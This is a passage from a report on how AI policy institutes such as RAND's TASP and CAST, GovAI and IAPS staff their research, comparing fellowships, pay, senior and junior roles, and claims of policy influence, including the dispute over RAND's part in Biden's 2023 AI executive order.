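Most of the fellows worked for the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). Its founding director, Jeff Alstott, had been a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He had also worked at the White House science office and managed programs in the intelligence community, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a conference biography. He was also a researcher, with the title of senior information scientist.

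Between the summer of 2025 and April 2026, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and the security of AI systems. The new Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) studies computing power, energy, AI security and law, as well as pandemics and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

Sella Nevo leads CAST as founding director, and Alstott is not among the eight leaders on RAND's *Staff* page. Bill Zito leads the work on AI policy, Erich Devendorf the work on AI security, and Steph Guerra the work on the overlap between AI and biology. Henry Willis, who runs the work on biological risk, is also a senior policy researcher and a professor at the graduate school. Jim Mitre, a defense policy expert who had led Global and Emerging Risks, the division above the center, became RAND's chief research officer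 in January 2026 (RAND, 2026), and Matan Chorev now runs the division. The center has therefore continued without its first director, but Matheny, on whom the gifts depended, still leads RAND.

The fellowship continued under CAST's name, and RAND also hired residents, who are employees on fixed terms. In July 2025, RAND advertised for AI policy research residents at three levels of experience, called associate, specialist and expert. Another RAND advertisement from that summer sought a technical associate with only a bachelor's degree. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offered a longer term at two levels:

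| Post | Minimum experience | Annual pay | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI policy associate, 2025 | Bachelor's degree | $47,100–$156,500 | 1 year |
| AI policy research resident, associate, 2025 | Doctorate; or master's and 3 years; or bachelor's and 5 years | $115,400–$167,300 | 1 year |
| AI policy research resident, specialist or expert, 2025 | Above associate level | $137,000–$246,600 | 1 year |
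| AI policy resident, associate, 2026 | Same as for an associate in 2025 | $110,900–$152,500 | 3 years |
| AI policy resident, specialist, 2026 | Doctorate and 3 years; or master's and 6 years; or bachelor's and 8 years | $126,400–$183,300 | 3 years |

The cost advantage of junior staff is much larger at RAND than at CSET. RAND's best-paid expert could earn more than five times as much as its lowest-paid technical associate, while CSET's highest senior fellow salary was less than twice its lowest research fellow salary. But RAND's residencies were mostly for people with experience. Someone with only a bachelor's degree needed five years of work experience to become an associate resident, which is about when the early-career stage ends.

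RAND gave the technical associate much of the work people expect from juniors in an organization that mixes senior and junior staff. The associate would build quantitative models and forecasts of export controls and AI chips, track the construction of data centers and chip factories, write code, and analyze data. The associate would also brief decision-makers and might eventually lead a team. The research lead for AI security policy, a more senior post, focused on Washington. The lead would run closed briefings and represent RAND in congressional testimony and agency meetings, while working closely with the technical teams.

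RAND also sought technical knowledge from experienced people. In another 2025 advertisement, it required visiting AI security residents to have managed technical teams, handled project budgets and mentored staff, and preferred those who had completed advanced training in cyber operations. Someone who has spent a decade breaking into computer networks may know more about protecting an AI company than a recent graduate in machine learning, and may also have better contacts in government.

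The first term grew from one year in the 2025 policy posts to three in the 2026 post. RAND had defended the shorter term as a way to create urgency. A three-year term gives a newcomer longer to learn how government works and gives RAND longer to benefit from the training that senior staff provide. But three advertisements are too few to show that RAND changed its policy generally, and the usual fellowship in 2026 still began with a six-month term.

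RAND may eventually need fewer juniors for some tasks. One of CAST's research areas is developing "AI analysts" that can do the center's own research at machine speed. Coding, data analysis and tracking new models are obvious candidates for automation. If that succeeds, junior researchers will need judgment or specialist knowledge to justify their posts, but may have fewer simple tasks through which to develop either.

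### What the technical staff produced

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND cites as an example of its work on AI security, examines how companies could protect the weights of their most advanced models from theft and misuse. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. The subject requires both engineers who understand computer security and people who know what foreign intelligence services can do.

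TASP's policy team also answered a White House request for comments on the AI Action Plan, and its Geopolitics of AGI team wrote about what AI as capable as people would mean for national security. Lennart Heim, who had come from GovAI, was one of the center's specialists on computing power.

RAND claims in its recruitment advertisements that the White House, US agencies and the European and British governments use the center's research. The claim is plausible, but it comes from an employer trying to attract applicants. The advertisements do not connect any of these reports with a particular decision or show how much of the work early-career staff led. Anyone could answer the White House's request for comments, so RAND's response is evidence that it tried to influence policy, but not that it succeeded.

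The claims about alumni have the same weakness. RAND lists former staff at the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress, the EU AI Office and the British and American AI safety institutes. Others went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list shows that a post at TASP could lead to important jobs, but it includes no numbers, and some of these people may have been well established before they joined.

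### The argument over Biden's executive order

The best evidence that RAND influenced AI policy comes from a dispute. Section 4 of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in writing the order. Senator Cruz repeated the story in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in the order's fourth section. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, about six weeks before Biden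 signed it.

RAND did not deny that it had helped. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's assistance a few days before the signing. A spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible, because RAND's staff could have sent drafts without Matheny writing any of them. The disagreement is about how much of RAND's text remained in the order.

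This is stronger evidence of influence than there is for CSET's chip research, since both the critic and RAND accept that RAND gave the White House proposals for the order. Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence because he gave it six weeks before the signing, when officials had probably settled much of the order. He may have recommended measures he knew they were already considering.

The episode is also stronger evidence about RAND's senior staff than about the fellowship. Politico identified the main contributor by a title that Alstott held, and he had worked on the same subjects at the White House. Matheny said in the summer or fall of 2023 that RAND had only recently invited applications for the fellowship, so anyone hired through that call had at most a few months to contribute. Junior researchers may have been among the "other staff", but the known facts fit a simpler explanation,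 that a former official knew what the White House needed and whom to send it to.

Cruz's complaint was mainly about money and personal connections. He pointed to the $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and to Matheny's place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He also noted that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy grantee that places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. In Cruz's view, RAND had helped write rules that would protect established AI companies from competition.

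Some of this is wrong or out of date. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Matheny had left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. But he was a trustee while the White House was preparing an order that would regulate Anthropic, and a senator could reasonably ask about that, even if Matheny kept away from the drafting.

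The letter contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked for any provision. The reporting rules also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, though a critic could answer that large companies can afford such paperwork more easily than new ones. RAND's general defense is that its research is free of commercial and partisan bias regardless of who pays for it. This statement of policy can't settle whether a donor's choice of which experts to fund affects the advice the government hears.

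A RAND paper that Cruz quoted had warned that a new president could overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The argument about funding continued after that. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner returned to Matheny's links with Open Philanthropy, which had by then renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. RAND still lists a donation recommended by Coefficient Giving among its unrestricted gifts for that year.

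## GovAI: young researchers first, senior policy staff later

CSET and RAND's AI program both grew under Jason Matheny, who had previously run a government research agency. GovAI had no former official in charge during its first decade. Researchers who had joined early in their careers rose to lead it, and in 2026 it sought people with experience in Washington to lead its expansion there.

### From Yale to London

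The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI. The organization traces its start to 2016, when it was a research group at Yale University, but the EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022) puts the founding in 2018, inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

In 2021 the group left Oxford and became a separate nonprofit. Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director after five years there, and Dafoe became president. Garfinkel had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and international relations at Oxford. In a review of that year, he wrote that leaving the university gave GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and designing programs.

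More experienced people sat on a new advisory board. They included Dafoe, the philosopher Toby Ord, Helen Toner of CSET, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which was GovAI's largest funder. In 2024 GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its legal and financial affairs, and the advisers became a formal board of directors. Dafoe and Cotra then stepped down, though Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, remains an outside affiliate.

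GovAI therefore survived its founder's departure, and unlike CSET in 2021 it had no former senior official waiting to take over. Its growth since then appears in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Three-month fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
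| One-year research scholars | 13 (to spring 2024) | 14 | 15 |
| Full-time staff at year-end | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.1 million | $11.9 million |

Garfinkel's introduction to the last of these reports gives 74 fellows for 2025 rather than 81, perhaps because it counts only full-time places.

A few donors paid for most of GovAI's work. In 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years. It said in two successive annual reports that it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser to find other donors, but nobody on its staff had a fundraising title in November 2026.

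The research leaders have included both professors and people with much shorter records. In May 2024 Robert Trager, a political scientist who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, led the work on international governance. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, led the work on economics. Jonas Schuett, who led the work on risk management, was still completing a doctorate in law.

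In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people. Fifteen were research scholars on one-year posts, and seven were research fellows or senior research fellows. GovAI has built its team around visiting researchers, whereas mid-level staff make up most of CSET's research team.

### Fellows, scholars and research fellows

GovAI's career ladder starts with a three-month fellowship. Fellows spend about two weeks choosing a project and ten weeks carrying it out, and they attend seminars and question sessions with experts. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* (2026) offers a $21,000 stipend. The program's first cohort had four people and very little structure.

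The next step is a year as a research scholar. Scholars choose their own projects, and some spend part of the year on loan to the British government's technology department or to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. A few then become research fellows, who have renewable two-year contracts, do independent research and mentor newer colleagues. People also join at later stages, or leave at any stage for a job elsewhere.

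Several people at GovAI have been promoted quickly. Alan Chan was a doctoral student in machine learning and a research scholar in May 2024, and was a senior research fellow by November 2026. John Halstead went from research scholar to director of research in the same period, but he already had a doctorate in political philosophy and had worked at two other research and philanthropic organizations. GovAI's scholars may be new to AI policy but have experience in other work. The 2024 group also included a former US diplomat and a former adviser to British Treasury ministers.

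Getting a GovAI fellowship has become much harder. Dividing places by applications gives an acceptance rate of about 3.6 percent for 2023, 0.4 percent for 2024 and 0.5 percent for 2025, though these figures are rough because many fellows apply the year before they start. GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, an August 2026 job advertisement, gives a rate of 0.2 percent, but also mentions nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year, which would be about 0.5 percent. Applications rose fourteenfold in one year, and many of the new ones were probably casual, so the rate is weak evidence of how strong the fellows are.

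Each fellow has a supervisor and a research manager. The supervisor, who comes from GovAI's staff or wider network, gives feedback on the research. The research manager looks after about ten fellows, meets each one weekly, and keeps track of goals, deadlines and the search for the next job. GovAI had 17 researchers on its own team at the end of 2025 and could not easily have supervised 81 fellows in a year without outside help. It had already expanded its pool of external supervisors in 2024, which it said the fellows' growing expertise had made possible. Supervision is a constraint across the field, and GovAI has eased it partly by having managers, who need not be leading researchers, do the coaching.

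GovAI also has more than two dozen outside affiliates, four of whom work at Google DeepMind. The affiliates include Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and Hiski Haukkala, whom the August 2025 version of GovAI's *Team* listed as chief of cabinet to the president of Finland. Another, Jade Leung, helped found and lead GovAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Others are former GovAI scholars and staff, so GovAI's senior network partly consists of its own former juniors.

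Such people can make introductions, and their names reassure people who haven't heard of GovAI. But their affiliation doesn't show that they direct anyone's work. The board of directors, which in November 2026 consisted of Toner, two academics and a technology entrepreneur, oversees the organization rather than individual papers. GovAI is a mixed organization because professors such as Trager and its own experienced researchers supervise junior researchers.

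### Where the alumni went

GovAI reports that about 60 percent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the program. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 went to the UK AI Security Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places. One research scholar from the first group later led a team at the British think tank Demos, another headed a major workstream at RAND, and a third founded an organization for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers.

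This is better evidence than RAND's list of alumni, because it gives a proportion as well as the most impressive destinations. It still doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, since there is no known comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out. In a 2024 survey, alumni estimated that the program had, on average, sped up their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50 percent, but they could only guess how their careers would have gone without it.

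Some alumni also had strong records when they arrived. Claire Dennis, the former diplomat among the 2024 scholars, now works on AI governance at Microsoft, according to the *Alumni outcomes* page of ERA, another fellowship program she attended. GovAI can claim to have helped her change fields, but she was already a professional.

### The policy team and Lennart Heim

The clearest case of young specialists becoming recognized experts is the three-person policy team that GovAI announced in 2022. Markus Anderljung, a former consultant at EY in Sweden, led it. Schuett covered corporate governance, meaning how AI companies should organize their own oversight. Lennart Heim covered compute governance, which uses control over computing hardware to regulate AI. The team planned to pursue a few topics at a time and leave most of the advocacy to other groups.

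Schuett wrote about ethics boards, internal audit and other ways for AI companies to manage risk. He and six colleagues also surveyed leading experts from companies, universities and civil society on 50 measures that AI developers might take to make their work safer, and found high agreement. GovAI reported that officials in the European Union and Britain shared the results widely. The method suited a junior team because the findings' authority came from the experts who answered. Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, later ran another expert survey with the OECD on the thresholds at which an AI system should count as too risky.

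Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on the case for regulating the most capable models. It proposed safety standards and discussed whether developers should need a license. Witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of Congress. Anderljung then became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The role is a more traceable form of influence than citations because it gave a GovAI researcher a formal part in writing the document, though it doesn't show which provisions came from him or from GovAI's research.

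Heim, a computer engineer, rose fastest. He entered through the winter fellowship "with limited experience", as GovAI put it, then became a research scholar and a member of staff. In January 2024, about two years after he started, he joined RAND. There he led research on computing power and was a professor of policy analysis at its graduate school, according to his Just Security author profile, *Lennart Heim*. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* dates his departure to December 2025.

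In a farewell note, GovAI credits Heim with shaping AI policy in the United States and Britain, but some of the supporting detail is weak. For example, Heim co-wrote a 2023 paper proposing that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and GovAI pointed out that the US government was exploring such rules. The federal order GovAI linked to dates from January 2021, before its policy team existed, so Heim did not introduce the idea to the US government, though he may have improved it or adapted it to AI.

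His career also makes "junior" hard to use as a fixed category. Heim was still an early-career researcher by years in AI policy when RAND put him in charge of a line of research, but officials were already asking for his advice, which made his standing closer to that of a senior figure. His title at RAND, associate information scientist, barely reflected that standing.

Heim advanced so quickly partly because his subject was new. Few people had studied compute governance in 2022, so he could reach the front of the field with two years of concentrated work. A newcomer to arms control or intelligence policy would be competing with people who had spent decades on it. Most fellows will not have a career like that of Heim, whom GovAI described as an advertisement for its talent programs.

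### The search for senior staff in Washington

GovAI was slower to establish itself in the United States. In spring 2024 it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington, but it later reported spending comparatively little time with American policymakers that year. It ran its first fellowship in Washington in October 2025. By July 2026 it had six researchers working on US policy and hoped to grow to dozens.

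That summer it advertised three posts to manage the expansion:

| Post | Experience sought | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Head of US Policy | Record of working effectively in Washington; ideally also of managing people and of producing or directing policy analysis; no minimum number of years | $170,000–$205,000 |
| DC Chief of Staff | Record of working effectively in Washington; research experience not necessary | $148,000–$205,000 |
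| DC Research Manager | Broad familiarity with US policy; at least a year in or around Washington preferred but not required | $105,000–$150,000 |

The first post would come closest to the senior role in a mixed organization. GovAI's *Head of US Policy* describes someone who sets the research agenda, recruits and mentors researchers, and builds relationships with policymakers. GovAI called the lack of such a person its "largest constraint" on growth in the city, but it was willing to consider people who could grow into the job. CSET, by contrast, required a minimum number of years of experience for its senior fellows.

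The chief of staff would stand in for Garfinkel in Washington and run the search for the head of policy. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* asks for someone content to work behind the scenes rather than become a well-known policy figure. GovAI thus split the work that a famous director might do alone between a person with outside standing and an organizer.

It is unclear whether GovAI filled any of the posts. By late November 2026, GovAI had closed applications for the chief of staff and the research manager, and no longer advertised for a head of policy. Its staff page listed nobody as Head of US Policy or DC Chief of Staff. It listed five research managers but not their locations, so one of them may have taken the Washington job. GovAI may also have hired people who had not yet started.

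GovAI already had some senior help. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, joined as a research scholar in 2025 and is now a senior research scholar. Martin Fukui, who runs the Washington fellowship, by contrast trained as a lawyer and came from an AI research center at Berkeley, according to GovAI's *Martin Fukui*.

The fellowships have also opened up to more experienced people. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) described them as an opportunity for "early-career individuals". The Washington program now invites experienced professionals as well as promising undergraduates, and can arrange part-time places for government staff and think tank researchers. Its past cohorts have included senior government officials, Senate staffers, military veterans and lawyers. In London, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) is for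 people who want jobs in areas such as communications, operations and policy engagement. GovAI expects most successful applicants to have relevant professional experience, and offers to adjust the terms for exceptional senior candidates.

GovAI has moved more slowly on a program specifically for senior people. It planned a senior visiting fellowship for 2025, but in November 2026 a senior visitor program was still only a possible project for a new staff member to pilot.

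### Influence without famous leaders

GovAI's record gives some support to the idea that strong young researchers can build influence without a famous leader. With no former minister at its head, GovAI wrote memos for officials and lent staff to the technology department when the British government was preparing for the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023. It later gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will keep the risks of their models acceptable.

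GovAI also had Oxford's name and the help of senior academics. Its 2021 publications included two papers that Korinek had written with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including Korinek, Trager and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. In 2023 Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington, but Korinek, a professor, had the more prominent role of giving evidence at a Senate forum on AI and work.

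Oxford's name explains GovAI's early years better than its later ones. GovAI formed its policy team after leaving the university, and its applications and spending grew most after that. But the university's reputation may still have helped, since GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford until April 2025 and Trager had a post at the university by May 2024. Nobody knows how officials would have received the same papers from three unknown researchers without a university affiliation.

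Timing probably mattered at least as much. GovAI had worked on advanced AI for about seven years when governments suddenly wanted advice on it in 2023, and few people of any age had studied the subject for longer. A group of young researchers who started today would face many more competitors who are already established.

GovAI also obtained senior judgment without hiring senior people. In a 2025 report, its researcher Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could raise the risk of bioterrorism. In one scenario, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and produced similar central estimates, though all of them were highly uncertain. A review like this takes a few hours of each expert's time and gives a researcher some of what a senior colleague would provide,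 but not introductions to officials or help choosing a question to study.

GovAI wanted those things from a head of policy in Washington, where it had less of a reputation than in Britain. The advertisement suggests that GovAI did not expect good research to be enough there. But it asked for a record of effectiveness rather than a former high post, so an experienced congressional aide or think tank manager could have met its criteria.

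## IAPS: a small institute that recruits fellows at two levels of seniority

Like GovAI, IAPS began with mostly junior researchers. It later hired former US officials for its leadership posts. Since 2025, its training fellowship has admitted people at two levels, fellows and senior fellows. The senior fellows come to learn about AI policy and are separate from the former officials who run the institute.

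### How a junior team acquired senior leaders

IAPS grew out of a team at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises donors and nonprofits. *RP's AI Governance and Strategy Team* (Aird, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team had 11 staff in June 2023 and gives job titles for eight of them, six of whom were research assistants or associate researchers. The three people working on US regulation planned to spend the next few months helping outside contacts who had "the connections and mainstream credibility to influence policy directly". The team hoped to build its own connections later.

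Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the institute later that year. Rethink Priorities continued to handle IAPS's operations and oversaw it through its own board. One co-founder, Peter Wildeford, had worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer and ranked highly in forecasting tournaments, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from MATS, a research training program. Zoe Williams, who was acting co-director for a time, had managed analytics and product teams at technology companies.

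Jenny Marron was the first former official in a leading post at IAPS, becoming director of policy and engagement in October 2024. She had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron as Director*. By the end of 2025 she was executive director. Wildeford, one of IAPS's founders, became chief strategy officer and has since moved to the AI Policy Network. Like CSET in 2021, IAPS had an experienced former official in place before he left.

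In 2026 IAPS hired Leigh Nolan, a more senior official, to run its policy work. Nolan had 14 years of national security experience and had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*. Brianna Rosen, who directs research on AI and national security, has nearly two decades of experience in government and academia, including at the White House, according to her IAPS staff profile, *Brianna Rosen*. None of the three is as well known as Matheny, but all have the experience of a senior figure and hold staff posts rather than advisory ones.

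IAPS's *Policy Director*, the advertisement for Nolan's job, describes a planned division of work that closely fits the mixed model. The director would build relationships in Congress and federal agencies, advise researchers on how to present their findings, and give final approval to sensitive documents. Researchers would lead briefings on their own subjects, but the director was supposed to protect their time for research.

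IAPS was slower to recruit eminent advisers. In August 2026 it was still only planning an advisory council, a network of senior affiliates and a group of non-resident fellows, according to its *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*. GovAI, by contrast, gathered well-known affiliates years before it looked for a head of policy in Washington.

### The permanent staff

IAPS probably has somewhat more than 20 permanent staff. Its job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 mention three researchers on computing power, six people on security, four on international strategy and four running programs. Adding the executive director, the managing director, the policy director and the policy director's two subordinates gives 22. The total is rough because the team sizes come from different dates and IAPS was hiring throughout.

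The research staff have four main ranks: research associate, researcher, senior researcher and manager. Managers need at least six years of relevant experience and must have managed a team, according to IAPS's *Senior Research Manager*, a 2025 advertisement. No published count shows how many people hold each rank, and people at the same rank can have different backgrounds. Theo Bearman, a researcher, had led work on AI regulation in the British government after working in banking and consulting, according to IAPS's *Theo Bearman*. Dave Banerjee, also a researcher, came through several training programs, including IAPS's own.

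Some of the original juniors have also moved into senior roles. Onni Aarne, an associate researcher in 2023, now leads research on computing power, and Williams is managing director. The former officials therefore joined IAPS after its specialists did, whereas at CSET the former officials came first.

Donors pay for all of this, and IAPS refuses money from companies. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a $2.9 million grant from January 2024, and Open Philanthropy added $0.8 million that April. These are large sums for a small institute, but without a published budget, readers cannot tell how much IAPS depends on its biggest donor.

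### How the fellowship works

The fellowship lasts three months. All fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington, where they receive training on AI systems and policy and attend briefings and roundtables. For the next ten weeks they work in Washington, in London or from home. Each fellow meets every week with an IAPS coach and a mentor from IAPS or another organization.

IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes the work as independent, but says that most fellows join a project their supervisor is already running and that IAPS accepts only a limited number of independent proposals. IAPS fellows are therefore more like temporary team members than GovAI fellows are, because GovAI fellows choose their own projects. Fellows on the research track aim to write something publishable. Those on the applied track, which is for people who want practical policy work, may run workshops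 or help assess grant applications.

IAPS seems to have introduced the senior tier in 2025. It did not label any of its 2024 fellows as senior, but its 2025 call for applications, which NoticeBard reposted, offered separate positions and stipends for the two levels. An automated check on Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, counted five senior fellows in the 2025 cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows | Senior fellows | Stipend for fellows | Stipend for senior fellows |
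|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | No separate tier | Not known | No separate tier |
| 2025 | 24 | 5 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 18 | 10 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| Spring 2027 | Up to 45 at both levels | | $18,000 | $24,000 |

The senior share of fellows rose from about 17 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026. Senior fellows received 47 percent more than other fellows in 2026, but that premium will fall to 33 percent in spring 2027. Their new stipend is equivalent to $96,000 a year, or $108,000 with a supplement for working in Washington or London. IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, a September 2026 advertisement, offers senior researchers $101,000 to $200,000. A former high official on the fellowship would therefore earn about as much as a senior researcher near the bottom of that range, which makes sense if IAPS is paying for a period of training rather than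 for the official's reputation.

Places are scarce at both levels. IAPS (2025) reported more than 5,600 applications for 29 places that year, an acceptance rate of about 0.5 percent, close to GovAI's. More than half of the most recent cohort extended their three-month fellowships by four to 12 weeks.

### Who joined in 2026

According to the biographies in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, nine of the ten senior fellows came from government, the armed forces, diplomacy or politics, and the tenth is a professor of public administration. Yvette Bourcicot was principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army for personnel matters and led teams that made policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, led its work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. Others included a Marine Corps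 pilot, a British diplomat and a former US foreign service officer.

The 18 ordinary fellows were a varied group:

- Three were undergraduates. Two of them studied computer science, and the third studied mathematics and political science.
- Seven were graduate students, in subjects including law, philosophy, public policy and software engineering.
- Eight were already working or had finished their studies. Among them were an AI engineer on satellite systems, an Australian government official and a former investor in AI startups.

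Ten of the 18 fellows had trained or worked in computing, data science or engineering. The cohort fits the usual picture of technical juniors and political seniors fairly well, but few were computing undergraduates, and not all were at the start of their careers. Tom Steer had spent six years in the British government, partly advising the UK AI Security Institute on testing advanced models. Matteo Bulloni had a doctorate in bioengineering and seven years of university teaching experience.

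Most of the senior fellows had worked on AI before the fellowship. All of their biographies mention work on the subject, though a few may describe work that began with the fellowship. Bourcicot had helped write the Pentagon's first governance framework for weapons that use AI. Calvin Duff, the British diplomat, had once built neural networks at a NASA research center and had just completed a GovAI fellowship. But most of the senior fellows probably lacked experience with policy for the most advanced general-purpose models.

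### Seniors who supervise and seniors who are learning

Senior fellows at IAPS do not supervise the other fellows. They have mentors and coaches of their own, so each additional senior fellow uses some of the institute's supervision capacity. Having ten senior people and 18 junior ones therefore does not mean that IAPS has plenty of supervisors.

IAPS staff and outside experts supervise the fellows. IAPS's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* says members of the four-person international strategy team regularly supervise fellows, and IAPS counts this as management experience when it hires a team leader. Supervising fellows therefore also gives researchers practice at managing people.

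An IAPS mentor can have a shorter career than the fellow they supervise. The featured mentors for 2026 included Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who had worked in the Senate and the White House, but also Aarne, who has worked on computing policy since 2022, and Mauricio Baker, a RAND researcher with a master's degree in computer science. A specialist with four years in the field could therefore supervise a former official with twenty years in government. The fellows' biographies do not list their mentors, so it is unclear how often this happened.

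Having a young specialist mentor a former official reverses the usual mixed model. This may suit AI policy well, because the official needs to learn which technical questions matter and the specialist may know them best. It could also go wrong if the mentor cannot judge whether the official's political advice is sound. IAPS's coaches and senior staff can help with that, but fellows still get most of their guidance from one mentor.

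There is little evidence that senior and ordinary fellows work together on projects. The clearest example comes from 2024, before IAPS had separate titles. Christian Chung, who had spent more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government, worked with Romeo Dean, a master's student in computer science at Harvard. They studied how countries might detect violations of an international AI treaty, and what the geopolitical effects would be. The pairing made sense because the project needed knowledge of both computing and foreign policy.

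In later cohorts, senior and junior fellows spend the first two weeks together and can discuss unfinished work at weekly sessions, and those in Washington share an office. IAPS reports that fellows in Washington consider their relationships with other fellows one of the most valuable parts of the program. But it assigns mentors and projects to individuals, and none of its published program descriptions mentions pairing a senior fellow with a junior one. The two groups probably work on separate projects for most of the three months.

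### What the fellows did next

IAPS published an account of all 12 fellows from 2024, which makes that cohort the easiest to assess. By the time it appeared, six had taken or accepted new jobs related to AI. Three of these jobs were at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit whose projects those fellows had worked on during the fellowship. One had led its contributions to two working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and another had run a public consultation before the 2025 AI summit in Paris. For these three, the fellowship seems to have served as a long job trial.

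The most experienced fellows changed jobs less. Chung continued a doctorate and planned to join RAND's fellowship. Christopher Covino, a former policy director in the Los Angeles mayor's office, kept his advisory job at the US cybersecurity agency and also began advising IAPS part-time. Job changes are a poor measure of success for senior fellows, because an official who returns to government knowing more about AI may be more useful than one who joins another think tank.

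There is less information about later cohorts. IAPS names employers of former fellows, including RAND and the Institute for Progress, but gives no proportion comparable to GovAI's 60 percent. It has also described the work of two 2026 fellows. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society on implementing state AI safety laws and brought senior people together to discuss ways of verifying how AI is used. Severin Field, a computer scientist, contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI and wrote about researchers' views on self-improving AI. In these examples the senior fellow used contacts and the junior fellow did research, which fits the mixed model, but IAPS chose both examples to advertise the program.

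### Chip research and Congress

IAPS's strongest claim of influence is about the work of its permanent staff. It says two bills in Congress incorporated its research in 2025. The Chip Security Act drew on IAPS's work on location verification, which lets an exporter check where an AI chip is, making smuggling easier to detect. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on IAPS's proposal for a whistleblower program at the Bureau of Industry and Security. IAPS also says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected its recommendations on location verification and research priorities.

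These claims are more precise than RAND's statements that officials use its work, and anyone can check them by comparing the bills with IAPS's papers. But IAPS is the only source for the connection, and no known statement from either bill's sponsors confirms it. IAPS was also not the only organization studying the subject. One of its 2024 fellows, a recent graduate, wrote a paper with CNAS on building such mechanisms into chips.

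Junior staff began the research behind the claims. In June 2023 Erich Grunewald, then a research assistant, was investigating whether China could smuggle large numbers of AI chips, and Aarne was studying what controls could be built into chips. Marron arrived more than a year later, and IAPS held considerably more meetings with policymakers in Washington in 2025. Plausibly, the juniors developed the ideas and the former officials helped bring them to Congress, but IAPS has not said who presented the research to the bills' authors.

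## Two comparison cases: a senior commission and a youth-led campaign

The four institutes all ended up with a mix of senior and junior staff, though from different starting points. Two other organizations began much closer to the extremes. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and its members included company executives, former officials and researchers. Encode began two years later as a network of student volunteers, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was 15 at the time.

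### The commissioners and the people who worked for them

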